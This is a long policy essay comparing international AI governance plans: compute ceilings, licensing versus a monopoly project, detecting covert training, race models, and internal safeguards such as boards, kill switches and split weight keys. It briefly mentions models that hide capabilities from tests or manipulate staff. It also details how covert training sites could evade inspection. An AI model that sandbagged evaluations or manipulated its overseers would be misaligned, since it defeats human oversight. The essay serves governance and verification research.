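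It would help to have a default that kept the ceiling where it was, and any disputed training method illegal, until both governments agreed to a change. The MIRI draft already comes close to this, because it starts from a ban, and a deadlock between the council's two members would presumably leave the ban in force. Under Plan A, the country that was behind could use the default to stall the other for its own advantage. That would strain the deal, but less than threats against data centres would.

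Members of an exclusive project would have the same disagreements, but they could settle them by a vote that would bind the only laboratory allowed to do the work. Plan A gives up this central decision-making to avoid concentrating power in one place.

The plan also gives up some privacy. Dozens of companies would be selling near-genius models, and governments would want to know what customers did with them. By the critic's account, the plan allows only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps their data. Another 100 million could offer a partial guarantee, and 100 billion would offer none, so the fully private share might be about a millionth of the total. The scenario's author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

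### How the two plans have converged

The people behind Plan A have moved closer to supporting a full halt since July. In the discussion under the launch post, one author wrote that the halt, which they call Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A". On 1 December, Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, went further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then negotiate either Plan A or Plan S. For Plan S, he links to the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

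The inspection tools are not ready for the more permissive option. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. A deal made soon might therefore look much the same at first, whichever plan governments had in mind.

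Lifland proposes a smaller interim step in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). Companies would regularly report how much of their compute goes to improving AI, to safety research and to serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. He argues that without such reports, a company could accept almost any limit on its research and then break it on computers nobody was watching.

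### Companies that the whole world can own

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would also leave development to companies, but he focuses on who owns them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Rival states could invest too, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from developing stronger models until they met safety standards. It would also promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom noted in June 2025 that the existing industry already came fairly close to this model.

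He trusts the arrangement because it relies on property law, which is old and well tested, while a new international body would have to earn its authority during a crisis. Investors in many countries would defend the companies against a government that tried to take them over. A rival state that owned part of the leading company would profit from the company's success and might race less hard against it.

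Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. An American project would score 0.96 even if all Americans shared it equally, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90–0.92. The difference is small, and it concerns how profit is distributed more than who has control. In his example, each share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held shares in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

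Open investment does not include a ceiling, but Bostrom says governments could add international agreements to it. Open investment would combine well with Plan A, because investors in every country could gain from whichever company did best. One of Bostrom's safeguards might also help enforce a ceiling. He suggests building data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded signal. He wants this to protect foreign investors from an American takeover, but the same countries could withhold the signal from a company that broke the ceiling.

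Investors might be an obstacle to a ceiling. Bostrom wants political and business elites to own shares so that they will resist interference with the companies, and a ceiling is interference that could cost them a lot of money. They might call it expropriation and demand compensation. A government that wanted to keep the option of a ceiling would have to state in its promises to investors that a safety limit does not count as expropriation.

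Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. A single company, with its rivals bought up or refused a licence, would be an exclusive private project. If there were several, they would need a shared ceiling to gain the time that a monopoly could take on its own.

He also doubts that a joint laboratory would do better. If states agreed to ban its competitors, they might be able to do the same for a widely owned company. He allows that China may be an exception, since it might close its own projects for an intergovernmental one but not for an American corporation. A ceiling that bound every developer equally would not require China to close its projects, because Chinese companies could keep working below it.

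## Whether a monopoly makes breaches easier to detect

Every plan for a ceiling, even one with a joint laboratory, needs a way to catch people who train forbidden models in secret. Advocates of an exclusive project can argue that a monopoly makes this easier, because nobody else would have a lawful reason to do frontier development. American officials and scientists worked out this argument for nuclear energy in 1946, but it is considerably weaker for AI.

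### The argument of 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, explains that the group began by looking for a workable inspection system and gave up.

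A country runs much the same mines and plants whether it wants electricity or bombs, so if every country could run them for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to show that somebody was misusing a lawful plant. Barnard and colleagues reported an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium needed for bombs. These inspectors would have to question staff of every rank as well as check the meters, and others would keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would accept such dreary jobs, and thought that an agency that did no research would soon fail to recognise new methods. Rivalry added to the problem, because a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

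They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to make bomb material. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, which would make it an exempt project in today's terms. Countries could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors, under light supervision.

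An inspector who found a uranium mine outside the Authority would not need to establish its purpose, because opening the mine would itself be illegal and would serve as a "red light". Barnard and colleagues wrote that it is "far easier to discover an operation that should not be going on" than to catch the misuse of a lawful one. They expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

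Governments never put the plan into effect, but the negotiations failed over politics and did not test the reasoning about detection.

### From uranium mines to training runs

The same argument applies to AI. A frontier model can do good or harm, and an inspector outside a data centre cannot tell which its developer intends. If governments banned frontier development everywhere except in one project, anyone else who trained a frontier model would be breaking the law, whatever the model was for, and inspectors would only have to show that the training took place. The project's own researchers, who would know the newest methods, could advise inspectors on what to look for.

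This reasoning is sound, but its most important step does not require a monopoly. The consultants of 1946 were comparing international ownership with a system in which any country could lawfully mine uranium. Today's alternative can be much stricter. Governments could license ten developers, publish a closed list of sites where they may work, and ban frontier development everywhere else. A training run at an unlisted site would then be a clear warning sign, as it would be under a monopoly.

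Existing licensing proposals come close to this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development. Under Belfield's proposal, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. If either plan added a closed list of permitted sites, development anywhere else would be as clearly illegal as it would be under MAGIC.

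A monopoly adds less. Inspectors would have fewer declared sites to measure, and a covert project would have fewer lawful employers of AI specialists to hide among. A new subsidiary advertising for pretraining specialists would look suspicious under a monopoly, but not when ten companies may train frontier models. How much this helps depends on what happens to the researchers who already have these skills. MacAskill's project would employ some of them by hiring existing companies, but a new institution like MAGIC might leave many out of work, and a covert project could try to recruit them.

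A single project could also make its own sites easier to inspect. Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority to leave some ore in the ground where audits would be difficult, and to choose the uranium separation method that was easiest to watch. An AI project could similarly build all its data centres to one plan, with chips and software that inspectors had already examined. Governments could demand the same of licensees, but would have to reconcile the different equipment of ten companies.

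A joint project could also make secrecy less of an obstacle to detecting breaches. An essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks argues that verification problems in AI compound one another, because every extra check may expose valuable information and every effort to protect that information leaves doubt about compliance. The member states of a joint project would own its code, so their inspectors could read it. To inspect rival companies, they would need technology that tests a model without revealing it. Plan A's publication rule would avoid the problem in another way.

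### One cheat among a thousand data centres

An illustrative calculation shows how little the choice of scheme affects the search for covert projects. Suppose there are 1,000 undeclared data centres, which may run AI models for customers but may not do frontier development, and that one of them is cheating. The inspectors' methods flag a cheating site 90% of the time and an innocent site 2% of the time. On average they will flag

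1 × 0.90 = 0.9 guilty sites

999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 innocent sites

so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4%. The answer is the same under a monopoly and under licensing, because both leave the same 1,000 data centres doing the same lawful work. Either law makes covert training illegal, but neither makes it look different from that work.

The figures are invented but plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that can draw more than 10 megawatts (MW). The detection rate of 90% matches the minimum that the organisation monitoring nuclear tests aims to achieve for one-kiloton explosions, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the organisation's network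 detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the public record cannot include activities that a state has kept secret. But a covert training run can look like a data centre's ordinary work, while few lawful activities look like a nuclear explosion.

A 4% chance of guilt is too low to justify sanctions but easily high enough to justify a visit, and 21 visits are manageable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors who find something ambiguous should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site closely, then use more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demand that the machines be stopped during the inspection. If a second, independent check had the same error rates as the first, a site that failed both would have about a 67% chance of being guilty. However, inspectors would miss more cheats, because only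 81% of guilty sites would fail both checks.

The false-alarm rate matters most. If it fell from 2% to 0.01%, nine in ten flagged sites would be in breach after a single check. Uranium mines outside the Authority would have had a false-alarm rate close to that, since nobody would have had a lawful reason to dig one. A monopoly on frontier AI might reduce false alarms somewhat, because there would be no other lawful developers. But even if it halved the rate to 1%, the chance that a flagged site was in breach would rise only to about 8%.

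### Ten licensees or one project

A monopoly has a clearer advantage at the declared sites. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of ten licensed companies has a 5% chance every year of training a model above the ceiling without the inspectors noticing. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one company does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

For a single project with the same 5% chance, it is just 5%. Over five years the figures are 92% and 23%.

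This comparison supports a single project only if the ceiling applies to that project too. An exempt project would exceed the ceiling on purpose, so inspectors could only check it against a separate, higher limit.

The single project would be no safer than the ten companies together if its yearly chance of overshooting were 40%. The companies could match a project with a 5% chance if inspectors brought each company's chance down to about 0.5%. The single project might do better than 5%, because an inspectorate with 300 staff could send all of them there instead of 30 to each company. It might also do worse, because it would have no competitors who understood its work and wanted to expose it. Still, the monopoly would keep its advantage unless the project were at least eight times as likely to overshoot as a licensed company, which seems unlikely unless the states that controlled it wanted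 it to cheat.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. All ten companies might rely on the same capability test, and if it missed a dangerous skill, they could all exceed the ceiling. They might also all adopt a published training method that worked better than expected. If their failures always coincided, the chance of at least one overshoot would be 5%, the same as for the single project, though ten forbidden models would then exist instead of one. If a shared cause accounted for three of the five percentage points, the chance of at least one overshoot would be about 21%. Competition, however, may make each licensee more likely to overshoot than the project, because a company that suspects a rival of cheating has more reason to cheat.

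Governments could also get most of the benefit without a monopoly. Three licensees with independent 5% chances of overshooting have a 14% chance of at least one overshoot, so cutting the number of licences from ten to three gives nearly three quarters of the risk reduction that a single project would. A single project may also have several sites, as MacAskill's would and MAGIC might. If the 5% chance applies to each site rather than each organisation, a monopoly with ten sites has the same 40% risk as ten licensees.

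These figures cover only declared developers. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four checks: that developers described their declared work accurately, that this work obeyed the rules, that nobody did undeclared work on known machines, and that nobody has hidden machines. A monopoly helps inspectors detect accidental breaches of the ceiling at declared sites. But somebody who plans to cheat will choose the route inspectors are least likely to notice, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden machines to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. If they are right, a monopoly mainly strengthens checks that a determined cheat would avoid.

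### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

The 1946 plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Uranium also had few commercial uses at the time, so an international body could take over the whole supply without disrupting much else. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

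Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in the world, and these chips have many lawful uses. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night, so inspectors who find a large data centre still have to find out what its chips are being used for.

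Training is also getting harder to distinguish from serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips must constantly exchange data, so heavy traffic between them is a useful clue that training is under way. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers. Baker and colleagues mention a proposal to lock chips into small fixed groups, which could serve users but would be impractical for training.

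The planners of 1946 similarly wanted to let countries run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which they thought would be hard to turn into a bomb. Within 12 days of their report's release, public questions about denaturing had led the army to convene Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety it offered, according to a State Department press notice (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Locked chips will need the same scrutiny because, although they should obstruct pretraining, a developer might still use them to produce the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

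A rule about owning chips would be closer to the rule about uranium. Baker and colleagues point out that if a treaty limits how much computing power anyone may own, inspectors need only look for hidden clusters and can ignore what the known ones are doing. Owning more than the limit would itself be the warning sign. Scher and colleagues propose a 16-chip limit that works this way without a joint laboratory. A project that owned every large data centre and rented out the capacity would resemble the Atomic Development Authority more than MAGIC does, but it would also control much of the world's computing industry.

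### How small a covert project could be

Inspectors' ability to find a hidden site depends on its size, and the size it needs depends on the ceiling. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites and the time each site would need for a forbidden training run, if every chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. MAGIC and the MIRI draft set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and MacAskill sets it at 10^27.

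| H100 chips | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 7 hours | 10 months |

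Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a study in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample and none below. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think a state that tried hard could hide a site of 10,000 chips, and that hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult but not impossible.

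A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is therefore far easier to police than one of 10^24. To break the higher ceiling within a year, a covert project would need a site that satellites can probably see, whereas it could break the lower one with equipment that looks like a hotel's air conditioning. With or without a monopoly, this is a problem for supporters of a low ceiling, because the limit that leaves the widest margin of safety is also the easiest to break unseen.

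The advantage of a high limit would also shrink. Chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Better algorithms bring a further gain, estimated at threefold a year. Together these trends would reduce the power needed for a given capability about 4.8-fold a year, or 110-fold in three years. A covert project that needs 100 MW today could then run on less than 1 MW. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that governments revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, but lowering a threshold does not help inspectors detect smaller sites.

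Barnard and colleagues offer some support for exempting the project from the ceiling. They wanted the Authority to do its own weapons research so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. An AI project working above the ceiling might likewise discover a cheaper training method before a covert project did, and warn the inspectors. But the same method would let covert projects be smaller, so a leak could cancel the benefit. A project bound by the ceiling could look for such methods only with smaller models, but it would have less to leak.

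### Tools that exist and tools that do not

A covert project needs chips, and inspectors may find it easier to track chips than to search for buildings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers began to track all AI chips at once. The difficulty is finding the 20.2 million chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them, but its survey of large data centres has located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If each matched an H100, a million chips in one place could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month.

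The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for the search. Images show a building and its cooling equipment but not what the chips inside are doing. Even the size of a known site is uncertain. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says the true cooling capacity can be double or half its estimate. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute.

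Electricity records would help find sites that satellites miss, but a constant load of 10 MW could also belong to a smelter, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified. A state could avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

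A covert project might instead split one training run between many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI has an interest in that conclusion because its proposed treaty depends on it. The conclusion is plausible for an operation with many accomplices, because each extra site adds people who might talk.

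Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six ways to verify an agreement, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these soon, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that intelligence gathering through human sources could be ready in less than a year. All three methods work best against large projects, since a small, loyal team may keep its secret. A monopoly might make whistleblowers more useful, because an engineer told to train a frontier model outside the international project would know at once that the order was illegal. A published list of licensed sites would also let engineers recognize an illegal order, without requiring a monopoly.

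The other three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round all three until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still have to design suitable devices for reading the traffic, and software that can use it to check whether a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. Governments would need small computing clusters that both sides could guard, so that neither could tamper with the analysis. They would also need tamper-proof cases for the machines, and tests that detect a faked record of a training run.

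A single project would be a convenient place to test this equipment, because its members could install it throughout the project and compare the results with what they already knew from reading the code. But the equipment is needed most in the data centres that serve customers, which would stay outside the project. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the equipment failed there, inspectors could still have the power cut off at every known site. This fallback would not cover sites the inspectors had not found.

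*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site. It notes that nobody had seriously investigated this before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states could agree to ban data centres on submarines and in bunkers. The reasoning of 1946 still works well for such a ban, because few businesses need a data centre in such places, and finding one there would be enough to prove a breach.

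## Whether the project would keep to its own ceiling and guard its models

A ban on outside development would not restrain the project itself. Its members would need another way to enforce its limit, whether that was the general ceiling or a higher one set for an exempt project. They would also have to guard its models, which many intelligence agencies would like to copy. Supporters of a monopoly have a partial answer to the problem of overshooting, which is that a laboratory without competitors would face no competitive pressure to exceed its limit.

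### What competition does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

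A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams therefore keep cutting until

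se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table gives the risk when µ and e are both 1, so that dropping every precaution gains a team as much ground as the whole difference between the least and most skilled.

| Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's skill | Risk if they know their own skill, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
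| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Teams' knowledge of their own and each other's skill makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, except when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

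Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which reduces both their number and their enmity. With two teams, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely when nobody knows anyone's skill. They did not work out what a single team would do, but their assumptions imply that it would choose complete safety, because a team that is certain to win gains nothing by cutting precautions.

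This is a good argument that a monopoly removes one motive for recklessness, but only that one. The teams in the model care only about who builds the AI and whether it works. They can always make it completely safe by going slowly enough, and they cannot choose to leave it unbuilt. A real laboratory might go as slowly as it liked and still not know how to align a superintelligence, which is the main reason for having a ceiling.

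### When the project suspects a covert rival

A monopoly would have no lawful competitors, but its managers might fear an unlawful one. The same model can show roughly how much that fear matters. Suppose the project thinks there is a probability q that one covert project exists, and expects it to be equally skilled and equally careful. Keep µ and e at 1 and let nobody know anyone's skill. Trimming precautions by ε now gains the project only qsε, because it helps only if the rival is real. It costs ε(1 − q/2), because the project wins for certain if it is alone and half the time if it is not. The gain and the cost balance at

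s = (1 − q/2) / q

If the project is sure it has a rival, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, as in the table. If it is 80% sure, the risk is 25%, even if the rival turns out not to exist. Below about 67%, s reaches its maximum of 1 and the project has no reason to cut corners. The threshold would be lower if skill mattered less, but a monopoly can evidently have some suspicion of a rival without compromising safety.

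People have misjudged rivals' progress before. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Its leaders went ahead with the first nuclear test despite fears of a small risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. Western observers have also sometimes overestimated Chinese AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply, although later analysis suggested that observers could have predicted the model's performance from existing trends. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

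*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers weak support for this worry. In this laboratory experiment, 172 pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the data failed to support the original hypotheses. If managers behave similarly, news that a covert project has pulled ahead would influence them more than a warning about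 the danger of their own work.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, conclude that secrecy can make AI development more dangerous, whereas ignorance made the teams in the first model safer. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. If the risk is high enough, both firms can keep to the safe pace, because each knows that the other would respond to a breach by racing. A delay before firms see each other's progress weakens this restraint, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, joint restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. The teams in the first model choose their precautions only once, so they have no way to reward a rival's caution.

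Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to a long agreement, in which states can watch and respond to each other for years. It suggests that the project cannot rely on mutual restraint with a covert rival, because the rival would hide its progress for as long as possible. Inspectors would have to detect that progress sooner. They would also need to reassure the project's leaders when they found nothing, because unfounded fear of a rival could lead the project to exceed its own ceiling.

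Fear of a rival can also make people careless about adding to a danger they already face. In one version of the AI race in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms remain exposed to risk after they stop scaling. A uniformly higher level of risk then prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. Managers who believed that a covert project was about to cause a catastrophe could reason the same way.

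A project exempt from the ceiling could speed up in response to a suspected rival without breaking any rule. A project bound by the ceiling would have to break it or ask its members to raise it, and asking would at least force other people to look at the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the officials who assess foreign progress work separately from the developers, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. This separation seems even more important in an international project, where each member's intelligence service might report something different.

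### Pressures that remain without a rival

Members would want a return on their money. If investors wanted 10% a year on the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost, a one-year pause would cost them $100 billion. Under his plan, even non-members in good standing would share the profits, so nearly every government able to criticise the project would earn more if the project went faster.

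A bound project would face less of this pressure. It would be the only seller of models at the ceiling, so it could make large profits without exceeding it, and its investors would have known about the limit when they bought their shares. Investors in an exempt project would expect the AGI they had paid for. Governments could also finance either project from taxes, as CERN's members do, but they would still have to explain to voters why it needed billions more for a model no stronger than the last.

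The staff might press for more capability too. People join a frontier laboratory largely because they want to build things, and many believe that a stronger model would cure diseases. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that, without strong safeguards, such an organisation will naturally favour employees who assess risk less cautiously. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If managers disagree about whether a model is safe and the leadership prefers to proceed, those who consider it safe are more likely to be promoted.

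A monopoly would also have a single management. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the disadvantages of an international project, and worries that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover. A poorly run laboratory might be slower than the best of several competitors, which supporters of a ceiling would not mind. But a slow laboratory can still make careless mistakes, and there would be no competitor studying similar models to notice them. Suppose two teams of testers each overlook a dangerous ability one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it only one time in a hundred. Competing companies do some of this checking without planning to, as Fermilab's physicists did when they looked for the same particle as CERN's. A single project would have to arrange it deliberately, for example by keeping two teams of testers who use different methods and do not see each other's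 results.

### Separate monitors and set checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed account of how a centralised project might restrain itself. It concerns a project run by the United States government alone, but most of the safeguards would also suit an international one. The report draws on semi-structured interviews, in which an interviewer prepares topics but follows up on the answers, with experts in AI safety and governance. It omits how many experts took part, who they were and what they were asked, so the proposals are better judged on their reasoning and on the precedents from other industries than as a survey of expert opinion.

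The main safeguard is a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse developers permission to proceed. Developers would have to stop before pretraining, after pretraining, before staff began using the model for their own work, and before anyone gave it access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board accepted their safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. Nuclear regulators use a similar standard. American reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

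A team of risk monitors would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe before every checkpoint. Its members would not decide what to do about the risk, because people who want a certain decision may skew their estimates to support it. In 1983 the American National Research Council recommended a clear distinction between these two tasks but did not recommend separate staff, because it feared the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate staff, with weekly meetings to keep them in touch. Another team would audit the alignment methods for flaws.

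Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, as any Toyota factory worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. They would do this through a colleague who had no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt to the monitors and auditors within the hour, and the board would make the final decision. A spy could use this power to sabotage the project, but only briefly, since longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

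These checkpoints would need some changes to enforce a ceiling. Much of a model's capability now comes from reinforcement learning, which takes place between the checkpoint after pretraining and the one before internal use. A model could be well below the ceiling at the first checkpoint and well above it at the second, when the forbidden model would already exist. The project would therefore have to test its models repeatedly during reinforcement learning and stop while they were still safely below the ceiling. It could take its testing intervals from the companies' safety frameworks. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared these in 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Even a doubling is probably too large an interval when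 a model is close to the ceiling.

The board of an exempt project would have to judge whether an unprecedented model was safe, which is harder than judging whether a model was below a fixed line, the main task of a bound project's board. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, partly because a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. The report concludes that following its protocols would delay AGI until scientists made breakthroughs. An exempt project that applied them honestly would therefore behave like a bound one for some time, as MAGIC would if it insisted on proof of safety.

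The board's independence would also be harder to arrange in an international project than in the American version, where Congress would give the board its powers by law. The states that wrote the international board's mandate would themselves own the project and want its products. They could protect the board by giving its members long fixed terms and requiring its consent to any change in its powers, but they would have to put these protections in the treaty before there was a valuable model to argue about.

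### Kill switches

MacAskill would give all nine founders kill switches that could physically stop a training run, whereas a board can only refuse permission. He intends the switches mainly as a guard against an American takeover, but a founder could also use one if the managers began training above the ceiling.

The draft does not specify whether one founder could act alone. If it could, the switches would be a strong but unreliable check. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance a year of shutting the project down by mistake or for leverage in an unrelated dispute. With nine founders, the chance of at least one such shutdown is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17% a year. Requiring three founders to agree would make accidents much rarer, but would also give a government that wanted the run to continue more time to dissuade the others from stopping it.

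A remote switch also conflicts with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks, which rules out remote shutdown, so the president would have to send the order through a designated person inside the project. Foreign leaders would need their own people on site, and those people would depend on the host country's guards for access to the machines. Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending a coded signal. This has the advantage that blocking the signal would stop the computers instead of keeping them on. The data centres would still need an incoming channel, though a very narrow one might be enough.

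MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse to give others such switches. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* mentions a milder alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. This would be much weaker. If the other eight founders owned half the chips and destroyed them all, a training run with three months left could still finish in about six months on the chips the United States owned.

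A kill switch of any kind stops only the machines its owners know about. If someone has copied the weights elsewhere, shutting down the original data centre won't stop the copy.

### Dividing the weights among nine founders

MacAskill would protect finished models by encrypting the weights and dividing them so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block use. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could therefore block the Five Eyes countries, but only if all four refused.

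Forethought suggests a technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In the simplest version, two people share a secret number. Imagine a graph on which a straight line crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each person one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so neither person alone learns anything, but two points fix the line and reveal the secret. To require six people, use the curve

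y = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where S is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Six points determine the curve and five do not. (Practical systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime, which ensures that five points reveal nothing at all.) Weights can fill a great deal of storage, so engineers would probably encrypt them with a short key and divide only the key.

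This protects a model in storage well. If spies had a 10% chance of stealing each founder's share, and the thefts were independent, their chance of getting six or more would be about 0.006%. The real figure would be higher, since the Five Eyes countries share information and one flaw in common software could expose several shares at once. The founders could also lose shares themselves, and losing four would lock them out of their own model.

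The treaty would give the United States 52% of the votes, but this rule would give it only one share in nine, and the other eight founders could unlock a model without it. American negotiators would probably ask for a rule that required their share as well as five others, which would still prevent the United States from acting alone.

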